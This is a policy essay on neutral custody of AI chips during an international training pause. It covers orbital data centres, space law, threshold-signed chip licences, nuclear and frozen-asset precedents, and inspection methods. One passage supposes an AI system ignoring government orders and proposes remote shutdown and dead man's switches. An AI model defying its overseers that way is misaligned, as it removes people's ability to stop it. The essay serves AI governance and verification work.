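At about a kilowatt each, 20.2 million H100-equivalents would need roughly 20 gigawatts, more than the 15.5 gigawatts calculated earlier, which assumed new equipment. In an essay that assumes the engineering will work out, the AI policy writer Leicht expects one gigawatt of orbital computing to take 250 launches of a rocket like Starship. Twenty gigawatts would then take about 5,000.

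The other sources suggest this estimate is, if anything, a little low. Forethought equates 145 Starship launches with about half a gigawatt, or about 290 launches per gigawatt. In NSDPI's model, cutting the launch price from $1,600 to $1 per kilogram saves $76.7 billion, which implies that a one-gigawatt system weighs about 48,000 tonnes and would take 320 launches at 150 tonnes each.

No rocket flies anywhere near that often with that much cargo. Starship had made 11 flights by early 2026, all of them tests, and had never flown the same upper stage twice. In Nvidia's December announcement, Elon Musk still described full reuse as a future goal. Falcon 9 flew about 165 times in 2025, but it carries only about 17 tonnes when its booster lands for reuse, so moving the same mass at that rate would take around 270 years.

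American approvals for Starship's launch sites currently allow 145 flights a year. At that limit, 5,000 launches would take about 35 years, and the first satellites would burn up 30 years before the last ones arrived. Storing the chips switched off would take about 1,000 launches, or seven years.

A government that wanted to move faster could raise the limit. In Forethought's slow scenario, Starship launches about 1,100 times in 2031, and at that rate the whole job would take nearly five years. In the fast scenario, it launches over 10,000 times in 2028, enough to finish in six months.

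But both scenarios assume that companies keep buying more data centres. A pause that stopped chip production would remove the customers expected to pay for the rockets, and governments would have to pay instead. If the world's stock of chips has now passed 50 million H100-equivalents, the estimate of 5,000 launches rises to about 12,500.

If a pause began in the next year or two, orbit could hold only a token share of the chips. Nearly all of them would remain within the owner's reach for years until they could be launched.

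### Who controls a satellite in law

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which the United States, Russia and China have joined, bars any state from claiming sovereignty over any part of space. But the state that has a satellite on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it, much as a flag state does with a ship on the high seas. Launching the satellite does not change who owns it. If it comes down in another country, that country must return it to the state of registry.

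These rules are the opposite of what neutral custody requires. If the United States registered a satellite carrying American chips, the chips would remain under American law while in orbit. Leicht notes that such satellites would still be subject to American court rulings, legislation and executive orders. A president who had withdrawn from the pause could order the operator to hand over the command link, and the treaty would support the president's authority to do so.

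The parties would therefore need a separate agreement to give the custodian control. The 1975 Registration Convention leaves some room for one. Its definition of a satellite's "launching states" includes the country that arranges the launch and the country whose territory or facility the satellite leaves from. When there is more than one launching state, they choose which of them registers the satellite, and they can make their own agreement about jurisdiction and control. An intergovernmental organisation can also keep a registry, as the European Space Agency does, and a custodian set up by treaty could perhaps do the same.

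Liability would complicate neutral custody in orbit, because every launching state remains liable for damage the satellite causes, whoever registers it. If an American rocket carried the chips, the United States could have to pay for a collision involving a satellite it had promised not to control. It would probably want some say in how the custodian flew the fleet, so the agreement would need to distinguish carefully between steering a satellite and operating the chips inside it.

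### The power of the launching state

Orbital custody would also depend heavily on whoever owned the rockets. Forethought considers Starship the only vehicle now on track to launch data centres at scale. China's comparable rocket, Long March 9, is not due to fly before 2030. If a pause began before then, China would have to hand its chips to an American company to get them into custody. Beijing seems very unlikely to agree to that, and Washington seems very unlikely to agree to wait for the Chinese rocket.

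SpaceX is also an awkward carrier because it owns a frontier AI laboratory. Under a pause, it would be one of the companies that had surrendered chips and the one best able to bring them down from orbit, making it a potential breakout owner. Tokos worries about SpaceX's market power on commercial grounds, pointing out that rival satellite companies such as OneWeb already rely on it for launches.

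Leicht makes a related argument that moving chips into orbit would concentrate government power over them. Today many authorities have some influence over a data centre, including the county that approves it and the state that supplies its power. Once the chips are in orbit, most of that influence passes to the few federal agencies that license launches and radio links, and to the local authorities where rockets take off. Starship flies from Starbase, Texas, SpaceX's own company town, whose mayor is a company executive. Leicht wants governments to decide who should have this power before the chips are launched, because an agency could otherwise acquire it by accident.

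A custodian might try to launch from somewhere else. Leicht lists Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia as democratic places with a clear path over the ocean to the right kind of orbit. But all of them are close American partners, and the custodian would still need a rocket. China would also have some leverage, because it makes most of the world's solar panels and the machines that produce them. Both sides might therefore be able to block the scheme, but that would not necessarily give them confidence in it.

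### What others could see and reach

Many countries can track objects in low orbit by radar or telescope, so an owner could not secretly remove chips from orbit as it might from a warehouse. A spacecraft sent to collect them would probably be noticed well before it returned to Earth.

Checking the inside of the satellites would be much harder. The Outer Space Treaty lets states visit each other's installations on the Moon, on a reciprocal basis, but gives them no such right in orbit, and inspectors could not get there anyway. They would have to check every satellite before launch and then rely on the signals it sent down. If they missed a hidden receiver or a flaw planted in the factory, it would stay in place for the satellite's whole life, because nobody could open the satellite to look.

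Forethought sees a security benefit in keeping people away from the hardware, since there would be no staff to bribe and no ports to plug anything into. But the ground stations would remain the weak point. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems across Europe through a single flaw in the ground network of Viasat, an American satellite operator.

The satellites would also be exposed to attack. Both Leicht and Forethought consider orbital data centres easier to destroy than those on Earth, because nobody can put them in a bunker. Forethought thinks a large constellation could still survive if its owner launched replacements faster than an enemy could shoot satellites down. A custodian could not rely on replacements during a pause, because no one would be making new chips.

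### Switching the chips off from the ground

Nobody can cut a satellite's power from outside. Leicht argues that if a company or an AI system ignored a government's orders, the government would therefore have only bad options. It could shoot down the satellites or hope that the company would still obey court injunctions. Closing the ground stations would not help for long if the operator had others. Leicht wants every satellite to carry a remote shutdown switch before launch, and a dead man's switch that stops the chips if contact is lost, much like Plan A's continue messages.

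For a custodian, the dead man's switch fails safely, because someone who blocked the signal would stop the chips instead of capturing them. But blocking it may not be very difficult. Forethought describes an Iranian campaign in 2026 that made Starlink terminals lose more than 80% of their data. SpaceX cut the loss to about 10% in some areas but never fully restored the service.

If the chips needed a fresh permission every hour, any state with good jammers might be able to interrupt everyone's AI services. A longer interval would prevent this but give a thief more time. If the interval were a week, a party that had seized the rest of the command link could finish a run of 10^26 operations before the permission ran out, since 700,000 H100-equivalents can do that in about four days. The custodian would also have to share control of the permissions so that no party could issue them alone, as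 it would on the ground.

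## What would neutral custody require?

Besides assigning control of the permissions that keep a satellite's chips running, an agreement would have to specify who has legal title to the chips, who physically possesses them, who operates them, who controls the cryptographic keys that unlock them, who can permit forbidden training to resume, and who can disable or destroy the chips. A company that runs its own data centre has nearly all of these powers. Custody would divide them so that no party had enough to train a model.

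### Dividing the powers

The table shows one possible division for chips that stay in use. Each party to the pause appears twice, as the owner of its own chips and as a rival of the other chips' owners.

| Power | Owner | Host state | Custodian | Rival parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Keeps it or sells it | Gives up any right to expropriate | Has it only if it buys the chips | None |
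| Physical possession | None | Guards the perimeter but may not enter | Runs the site and guards the chips | Observers on site |
| Operation | Sends approved inference work | Supplies the electricity | Loads all software and assigns all work | See the records |
| Cryptographic keys | One share | One share | One share | One share each |
| Permission to resume training | Must agree | No vote | Carries out the decision | Must agree |
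| Authority to disable or destroy | Can ask for a stop | Can cut the power | Can switch off at once, but may destroy only in cases the treaty lists | Enough of them together can stop the chips |

This division makes the chips easy to stop and hard to start. The host can cut the electricity but can't load software, and the custodian can load software but can't unlock the chips without other key holders. Legal title matters least in the short run, because a company can't train with chips it owns but doesn't control, but it matters more when the pause ends and the owner asks for them back.

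If the custodian keeps the chips switched off in a warehouse, nobody operates them or sends messages, so almost the only thing that matters is who possesses them.

Plan A instead gives control of each country's continue messages to its rival. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that this gets complicated once a third power can build dangerous AI. If Europe caught up, the United States could presumably reach some of its data centres and China could reach others. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones it could not reach itself. Under shared control, each party would hold a share of the key to every chip, wherever the chip was, but no party could stop a rival's chips alone.

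### How several key holders approve a message

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of continue message called an offline licence, which allows a chip to do a fixed amount of work. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows down until it receives another licence.

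A digital signature secures the licence. The issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't create signatures. Each licence also names one chip and carries a higher number than the last, so nobody can use it on another chip or use it twice.

In this basic design, whoever has the private key controls the chips. O'Gara and colleagues mention licences from several parties only as a subject for further research, but cryptographers already have a suitable tool, the threshold signature. It splits the power to sign among several holders and requires a minimum number of them to take part. Suppose there are seven holders: the United States, China, the custodian, the host state and three other governments. Any five can approve a licence. The process would go like this:

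1. The seven holders generate the key together. Each ends up with one share, and the complete private key never exists in any one place.
2. Engineers put the public key into each chip, in memory that nobody can change.
3. The custodian asks for new licences, listing the chips, the amount of work and what the work is for.
4. Each holder checks the request against the latest inspection reports. If it agrees, it uses its share to produce a partial signature.
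5. The custodian combines five partial signatures into one complete signature and sends the licence to the chip.
6. The chip checks the signature, its own identity number and the licence number, and then unlocks the allowance.

If approval takes k of n shares, any k holders can start the chips and any n − k + 1 can stop them by doing nothing. When approval takes five of seven, three holders can stop the chips. The United States and two close allies could therefore halt China's chips, but the United States would need four other holders to run its own. A threshold of six would make a forbidden run harder to approve, but any two holders could then switch off everyone's AI services.

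The parties could set different thresholds for different uses. Five of the seven signatures might be enough for inference, while a licence to train above the limit could require all seven, under a separate key.

The chip would also have to distinguish training from inference. O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities a meter could count, including clock cycles, energy, arithmetic operations and the data that passes between chips. Clock cycles are relatively easy to count, but training and inference both use them. Traffic between chips is more useful because training at scale needs so much of it. A licence for inference could allow plenty of arithmetic and very little traffic. That traffic limit would also slow down the largest models, which run across several chips even for inference.

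A larger allowance would give a thief more time to use the chips, as it would with a satellite's permissions. At the speeds assumed earlier, a 100-megawatt site with 130,000 H100-equivalents performs about 4.5 × 10^24 operations a day. Someone who seized the site just after it received a day's allowance could complete less than a twentieth of a 10^26 run. The world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents could together finish that run in about three and a half hours. A daily allowance would therefore be short enough to guard against the loss of one site, but the custodian would need a much shorter one to guard against losing all of them at once.

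### When the messages stop

If one of the seven holders refuses to sign, nothing happens to the chips. The refusal still warns the others of a possible problem, and the agreement could require the holder to explain why within a day or two so that they can investigate.

If three refuse, every chip on the list stops when its allowance runs out. Banks, hospitals and ordinary users could lose AI services they depend on, and the holders would know this before they refused. A government could threaten to withhold its signature over something unrelated, such as tariffs. A partial remedy is to put all the parties' chips on the same list, so a government that blocks the list also stops its own chips. This works poorly against a party that kept a large residual stock at home, because it would lose less than the others.

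Messages can also stop by accident, since a cyberattack might disable three holders' computers or a cable might break. O'Gara and colleagues note that an unlicensed chip could run at reduced capacity rather than shut down. A custodian's best fallback would be to block nearly all traffic between chips without limiting their computing speed. Single machines could then keep running smaller models for customers, but nobody could combine the chips for a large training run.

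Forethought's biggest worry about Plan A is that a country that catches its rival cheating will decide not to destroy anything, because the economic cost is certain and immediate. With continue messages, the chips stop if the key holders hesitate, whereas a switch works only if someone presses it. But destroying the chips would still take a decision, and the custodian's staff would need to know in advance whose order to obey.

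### Chips that have no lock

The chips that would go into custody cannot do any of this today. O'Gara and colleagues warn that changes to chip designs could take several years to reach production, while the stock of chips without such controls keeps growing. If a pause stopped chip production, the improved chips would never arrive, and the custodian would receive only chips without these controls.

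Some controls may be possible through firmware, the basic software that starts a chip. Many chips already have Secure Boot, which blocks firmware without a valid signature, and a firmware update could add a check for licences. But current chips accept firmware signed by their maker, so Nvidia could sign another update that removed the check, and a president who had left the agreement could order it to do so. The maker's signing key would also have to go into shared custody.

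Firmware is also weak against people who physically hold the chips. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to avoid getting caught from those who will spend heavily and don't mind being caught. A state that has just seized a data centre is in the second group. Forethought adds that a country could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism before it broke out. Under custody, it would have to do this before handing over the chips, so the custodian could not assume that they arrived unaltered.

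Sealed enclosures that detect tampering might help, but they make cooling and repairs harder. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that even a low false-alarm rate per chip becomes a serious nuisance across thousands of chips.

The custodian could put the lock on the building instead. Circuit breakers and network switches would disconnect the chips unless they received a message signed under the same five-of-seven rule. This would prevent misuse at the site by a dishonest manager or on orders from abroad, but it would not stop soldiers from loading the racks onto lorries and using the chips elsewhere. For existing chips, only guards, distance and the means to destroy the chips can prevent removal.

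### Iran's uranium and the fuel bank

Governments have tried several times to place one country's nuclear material in another country's custody. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, was involved in each case below.

| Arrangement | Uranium | Owner after the transfer | Terms of return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 2010 | 1,200 kg, low-enriched | Iran | On Iran's request if others broke the terms | Never carried out |
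| Russia, 2015 | More than 11,000 kg, low-enriched | Russia | None, since Iran received natural uranium in exchange | Completed |
| Fuel bank in Kazakhstan | Up to 90 tonnes, low-enriched | The IAEA | None, since no country deposited it | In place since 2019 |
| Proposals for Iran's stockpile, 2026 | 440.9 kg at 60 per cent, by the last estimate before the 2025 strikes | Unsettled | Iran reportedly asked for a guarantee | No transfer by late November |

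The Turkish proposal came closest to neutral custody. Under the Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (2010), which Iran, Turkey and Brazil signed in Tehran, Iran would deposit the uranium in Turkey within a month and remain its owner. Iran and the IAEA could station observers there. In return, Iran would receive 120 kilograms of fuel for a research reactor in Tehran within a year. If the terms were "not respected", Turkey would return the uranium swiftly and unconditionally at Iran's request.

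The declaration named nobody to judge whether the terms had been respected, so Iran could have complained that they hadn't been and taken its uranium back, and Turkey would have had no grounds to refuse. If a custodian of AI chips accepted the same clause, an owner that wanted to break the pause could reclaim its chips in the same way, and the custodian would do little more than store them until then.

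Other governments had further reasons for doubt. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Proposed LEU deal* (2010) reported suspicions that Iran was trying to delay new UN sanctions. Iran had also kept enriching, so 1,200 kilograms, which was most of its stock when negotiators first discussed that amount in 2009, was only about half by May 2010. France, Russia and the United States each replied with the same paper listing concerns (IAEA, 2010). The Security Council passed the sanctions that June, and the uranium stayed in Iran.

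The 2015 shipment succeeded partly because Iran gave up any claim to the uranium it sent, so the arrangement was not custody and there was no return clause to argue about. *Iran Hands Over Stockpile of Enriched Uranium to Russia* (Sanger and Kramer, 2015) describes it as technically a fuel swap, in which Iran received natural uranium, some of it from Kazakhstan. RFE/RL's *U.S. Says Uranium Transferred From Iran To Russia* reports that the cargo included all of Iran's 20 per cent enriched material that was not already in fuel plates. Iran could keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. USIP's *Progress on Enacting Nuclear Deal* quotes Secretary of State John Kerry as saying that the shipment alone more than tripled Iran's breakout time, which had been two to three months.

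The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran passed the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019 and was enriching to 60 per cent by April 2021. The transfer of uranium to Russia was not reversed, but Iran didn't need that uranium because it had kept centrifuges and could make more. The equivalent for AI would be making new chips.

Kazakhstan's fuel bank has the best rules of the four. The IAEA bought the uranium with about $150 million from donors and keeps it at a metallurgical plant in the east of the country. A government can buy some at the market price if its normal supply fails and it has no unresolved problems with inspectors. The agency wrote these criteria before it had any uranium to release, and its agreement with Kazakhstan protects the stock from the Kazakh government. The agency also negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China, because Kazakhstan has no sea route. But nobody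 surrendered this uranium, and anyone can normally buy the same thing commercially. Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer and has no reason to steal it, so the arrangement has not been tested against the temptation that a stock of AI chips would create.

The 2026 negotiations, which followed two rounds of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, returned repeatedly to the question of who would hold Iran's enriched uranium. In May, ARY News' *Iran laid out counterproposal to US over enriched uranium* (2026) carried a report that Iran had offered to dilute some of its highly enriched uranium and send the rest to a third country. Iran wanted a guarantee that it would get the uranium back if the talks failed or Washington later quit the agreement, which was a reasonable request after Washington quit the previous nuclear deal in 2018. On the same day, investingLive's *Iran is ready to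 dilute highly enriched uranium* (2026), relying on a single source quoted by Al Jazeera, reported that Iran had refused any transfer abroad and that Washington had refused to let the uranium go to Russia.

Russian President Vladimir Putin was still offering to store the uranium, according to DW (2026), and RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that by June negotiators were also discussing Kazakhstan. Iran resisted, reportedly because its supreme leader thought that sending the material away could leave the country more exposed to attack (Davenport and Rostampour, 2026, *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*). An owner of AI chips might reason the same way, since handing them over would make it less of a threat to others, and some governments may want to remain a threat.

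The memorandum that the two presidents signed on 17 June avoided the problem. It set on-site dilution under IAEA supervision as the minimum and left the details to 60 days of talks, according to Gulf News' *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal* (2026). Those talks produced no final agreement. The New Indian Express' *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days* (2026) reported that an October draft again included transfer to an agreed third country. In November, the head of Iran's security council said that Iran would not remove "a single atom" and had told Moscow so, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

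By then nobody outside Iran knew exactly what uranium there was to transfer. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that inspectors had lost access to the bombed sites but saw regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels where they believed the uranium was. Moving chips into custody early, while owners still cooperate, would avoid some of this uncertainty.

### Frozen money

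Countries already leave enormous sums with foreign custodians. Central banks keep reserves in foreign currencies and often store gold in London or New York, on the understanding that they can get it back on request.

Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Most of the money was in Europe, much of it at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks around the world. Euroclear was not a party to the conflict, but it had to obey European law. In 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and repay the loan from the profits on the frozen assets.

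The Bank of England likewise refused, from 2018, to return about 31 tonnes of gold to Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela. Britain later recognised Maduro's rival as president, and British courts followed the government's view on who could give instructions about the gold.

An arrangement in Qatar is closer to what an AI agreement might set up. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, the United States allowed South Korea to send about $6 billion of Iran's oil money to accounts in Qatar. Iran could spend it only on humanitarian goods such as food and medicine. The custodian was a third country that both sides accepted, and the permitted uses were clear. A month later Hamas attacked Israel, and American officials told Congress that they had agreed with Qatar to keep Iran from using the money, although nobody had accused Iran of misusing the accounts.

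Iran has had the same experience in 2026. During the summer it insisted that talks in Doha were about carrying out parts of the memorandum, including the release of its frozen assets, according to the Iran Herald's *JD Vance dismisses Iran's peace talks denial*. In November, RFE/RL still listed access to those funds among Iran's demands. The Arms Control Association reports that Trump said the United States no longer needed a deal partly because "we've got their money".

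None of these custodians had to be dishonest. Each was subject to or dependent on a government whose priorities changed. A custodian of AI chips that behaved this way towards a breakout owner would be doing its job. But it might do the same to an owner that had kept its promises, because of a war or trade dispute unrelated to AI. Governments that expect this will hold back more chips or refuse to hand over any.

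A host could also use seized chips sooner than frozen money. It could begin using working chips the day it seized them, whereas European governments froze Russia's reserves quickly but argued for years about whether they could spend them.

### The rules an agreement would need

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes from almost 25 years of nuclear diplomacy with Iran that vague agreements fail and that precise ones can succeed even if they permit more than the negotiators would like. It criticises the June memorandum for failing to reflect this. A custodian's written rules for what its staff do in a dispute would need to be just as precise.

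The parties would first have to choose a custodian. A suitable one would have no frontier AI company, no military alliance with either side and enough money to survive a boycott. Each party would want a veto over the choice, like the one Washington apparently used against Russia. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would develop safeguards and monitor compliance, backed by a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity. The registry could supply the records a custodian needs. But Belfield's agency would inspect data centres run by others, while a custodian would also have to employ guards and engineers. States would join Belfield's scheme because members could buy advanced chips. A pause that stopped production could not offer that incentive, and members would have to give up the chips they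 already had.

Such an agency might also take too long to build. Belfield notes that the nuclear regime took decades. 80,000 Hours notes that Plan A has no central regulator, and Astral Codex Ten stresses that the deal should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Adding a custodian brings back the need to trust somebody. A board with members from both rivals and several other states would reduce that need, but the rivals could use it to obstruct each other.

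Compensation would be expensive. Judging by the Lake Mariner site, computing equipment costs a little over $20,000 per H100-equivalent, so the 20.2 million H100-equivalents would have cost more than $400 billion new. Many of the chips are now worth much less. A pause would change their value again by banning their most demanding use and making the remaining chips scarcer. The parties would do best to base compensation on prices from a date before the negotiations became public.

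The custodian could buy the chips, as happened in effect with Iran's uranium in 2015. The owner would then have no claim to their return, and could use the money to repay any lender that had taken the chips as security. Alternatively, the owner could keep title and receive rent, which costs the custodian less at first but postpones the argument over returning the chips. The custodian could also pay in kind. Iran gave up enriched uranium and received natural uranium, which was useful but much further from a bomb. The equivalent for AI chips would be chips designed only for inference, or a guaranteed amount of inference on the custodian's machines.

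The list of permitted uses should be short, and any other use should require a new decision. If the chips run, the custodian could serve the owners' customers and pass on the income. The agreement would also have to bar unintended uses, including the host's own AI projects, and protect the chips from sanctions, creditors and court orders. Such protection can fail, as frozen reserves show, but without it the custodian would have no legal grounds to refuse a court's demand for the chips.

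The hardest rule to write is the one for returning the chips. The Turkish version, which let the owner demand its property back whenever it alleged a breach, would make custody pointless. A rule that nothing goes back until every party agrees is much safer for the pause, but it could leave a government that had complied without its chips while its rival broke out. In May 2026 Iran asked for something in between, a guaranteed return if the other side quit. Under such a rule for chips, when one state left the pause, the custodian would ship the other states their chips and so help restart the race.

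A better rule might compensate the parties that complied without returning their chips. If one party broke out of the pause, the custodian would keep everyone's chips, and the compliant parties would receive money and extra inference capacity from the offender's share. A standing panel would decide by a fixed date whether a breach had occurred, and the chips would stay in custody if it could not agree. This rule would protect the pause better than it protects governments that comply, so some governments would refuse to sign.

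The agreement should also cover the loss of the custodian, for example if an army occupied the host state or one party gained control of the custodian's board. The key holders could then stop approving licences and generate new shares of the same key for a successor named in advance, without altering any chips. Old shares don't work in combination with new ones, but five former holders who had secretly kept their old shares could still sign together. The holders would therefore need to renew the shares regularly and never replace too many members at once. These steps would not recover chips that have no built-in lock. For those, the custodian would need several separate sites, so that a successor could take over the ones that remained, and standing orders to destroy any site it was about to lose.

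The custodian might also break the pause itself by training a frontier model on the chips. With all 20.2 million H100-equivalents in working order, it could finish a training run of 10^28 operations in about two weeks, which no company could do today. Splitting the chips among several custodians would help as little as splitting them among host states. Denying the custodian the other things it needs for training would help more. The agreement could forbid it to hold frontier model weights or employ people who know how to train such models, and could require guards and technicians from rival states to work each shift together.

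Storage also lets the host use electricity demand as a simple check that the chips are idle. The 7,900 chips that could finish a 10^26 run in a year would draw about 6 megawatts. A warehouse that was supposed to need power only for lighting, climate control and alarms could not draw that much without the electricity supplier noticing, unless the custodian had brought in its own generators.

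## How could the parties check that the chips were handed over and stay under control?

An electricity meter on a warehouse can show that nobody is running the chips inside. The parties would need other checks to confirm that the crates contain chips, since a crate of bricks uses no electricity either, and to find any chips the owner never declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: making sure that chips the inspectors know about do no forbidden work, keeping new chips from anyone outside the system, and finding chips that already exist outside it. They expect known methods to be enough for the first two tasks, although parts of both are unfinished. Finding hidden chips fails first, because the less computing power a violation needs, the smaller the sites that inspectors have to find.

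Relocation mainly helps prevent chips from escaping custody. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state that wants to cheat will choose the route inspectors are least likely to detect. Even perfect custody of the declared chips would therefore add little if hiding other chips were easy.

### One batch, from declaration to arrival

The 100-megawatt data centre described earlier has about 700 racks of 72 chips, or roughly 50,000 chips. The owner starts by declaring each chip's type, serial number and position. This declaration proves nothing by itself, but inspectors can check it, and a false entry is a violation. A dishonest owner can still leave chips off the list.

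Inspectors then compare the list with the records of the companies that made, sold and shipped the chips, to see whether the owner declared everything it is known to have bought. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates document checks as low in effectiveness when used alone. Chips often pass from Nvidia through server builders and a few large distributors to scattered resellers, and sellers can forge papers or hide behind shell companies. Production totals are harder to fake because few factories make the parts. Subtracting all declared chips from the number produced would show roughly how many were missing worldwide, but not who had them.

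Next comes a physical count, which shows whether the declared equipment is really there. Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the declared chips are fake, a random sample of n chips will contain at least one fake with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, inspectors would need to examine about 3/f chips chosen at random, where f is the fraction that are fake. Suppose Chinese owners declared all 1.12 million H100-equivalents they were known to have but replaced 7,900 of them with fakes, keeping enough real chips for a training run of 10^26 operations in a year. The fakes would make up 0.7% of the total, so inspectors would need to examine only about 425 chips, treating each as one H100-equivalent. For the same number of fakes in the much larger US stock, they would need to examine about 5,500.

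The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a fake, but a 2026 American indictment suggests that they may not. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China, and that inspectors were shown non-working replicas with copied labels as part of the scheme. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present and testing whether the equipment works. Before the site shuts down, inspectors could also ask the owner to run every machine at full load, then compare the electricity used with what the declared number of chips should use. A large shortfall would be obvious, but normal variation between machines would probably hide one of 1%.

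Identity checks have to show that a working chip is the one on the list. Many recent chips hold a secret cryptographic key they can sign messages with, and a signature is much harder to fake than a sticker. But a state with a good laboratory might extract the key and put it in another device. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tests a method that needs no stored key. Parts of a chip race to reach a shared counter, and tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which they arrive, which serves as a fingerprint. A random number changes the race each time, so the chip's holder can't replay an old answer.

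In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. This is promising, but the sample is very small. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the fingerprint stays the same after a chip is transported or switched off and on, both of which relocation involves. They also intended manufacturers to record the fingerprints before sale, but for pre-pause chips, inspectors would have to record them in the owner's data centre. A match on arrival would then show only that the same chip had made the journey.

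The inspectors then crate and seal the racks. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used numbered seals on nuclear material for decades. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the crate since the inspectors closed it. It doesn't stop anyone from opening the crate, and it is useless if the wrong contents were sealed inside. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors routinely examine a random sample of tamper-evident enclosures, since signs of tampering are useful only if someone notices them.

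Transport is a weak point because nobody can check a chip electronically while it is in a crate. Inspectors from the rival state would have to travel with the load or at least watch it leave and arrive. Even a small loss could be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. About 43 of the 700 racks hold 7,900 H100-equivalents, and one large cargo aircraft could carry all 43.

On arrival, the custodian and the inspectors check the seals, count the crates, and switch on a random sample of chips to repeat the identity tests. If the earlier checks were sound, this proves that the batch reached the custodian. Other inspectors should go back to the empty data centre. Nuclear inspectors compare buildings with their declared designs to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

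Monitoring then has to continue for as long as the pause lasts. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts cameras in containers that reveal any tampering, and a data centre could place each camera in view of another. Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now produce convincing live video, so they suggest combining cameras with laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment. A rival could also pick a serial number at random and ask to see that chip within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald propose such requests for exported chips, with the owner shipping the requested chip to a nearby American embassy. A custodian could bring it to the inspectors' room instead.

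### Finding a chip by the delay in its reply

A running chip can help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the round-trip time. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond must have come from less than 150 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the position.

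The test shows that whatever holds the key is nearby, but that may not be the chip if someone has copied the key. A fingerprint could replace the key, but Tee and Happel's takes about 2.9 seconds to produce. A 1% variation in that time is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 4,000 kilometres and back. Producing the fingerprint would have to take far less time, or a far more consistent time, for it to show both which chip was answering and where it was.

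In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that remote location checks would probably require more secure chips first, mainly to protect that key. Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless list delay-based checks among the methods governments could introduce within about a year, and report that engineers have made a rudimentary version work on H100s. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a version that uses its own servers. China would be unlikely to accept an American company's servers as proof, so the custodian would need its own.

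The American chip industry has been less encouraging in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November 2026 senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do the location checks. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

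Export officials mostly face smugglers. A state that had broken out of a pause would have far more resources, so a method good enough for export control might not be good enough for custody.

### Chips that are off and chips that are running

Inspectors need only measure a chip's power use to prove that it is off. Any substantial use is a violation, whatever the chip is doing. Inspectors don't have to know what training looks like, see anyone's models, or decide whether an unusual reading has an innocent cause. They can also check that power cables are missing, and guards can notice a new cooling system. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat switching the chips off as the reliable fallback when inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing.

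Proving that a running chip does only permitted work is much harder. The inspectors need to know that the chip did the declared work and nothing else, but the owner and its customers want to keep their models and data secret.

Inspectors can check that declared work happened by repeating parts of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes one way to do this, designed for customers of commercial clouds. The operator divides the model's layers into blocks. For each request, it records the numbers that enter and leave each block, and a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The checker picks a block, repeats the calculation in a protected part of a computer, and compares the results. If the operator used a different model or invented the answer, the numbers won't match.

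Rival states must both trust the computer that repeats the work. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster that the inspectors operate inside an outer room, which the other side guards to limit how much information leaves. Building one would be slow, and researchers still need better ways to recognise records fabricated to pass the test.

Even a perfect rerun doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, inspectors can measure power or network traffic. Chips that train a model together calculate and then exchange results about once a second, and they use less power during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a technique from sonar to detect this rhythm even as its frequency drifts. In the paper's simulations, a meter that took two readings a second detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes,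 and raised a false alarm 1% of the time.

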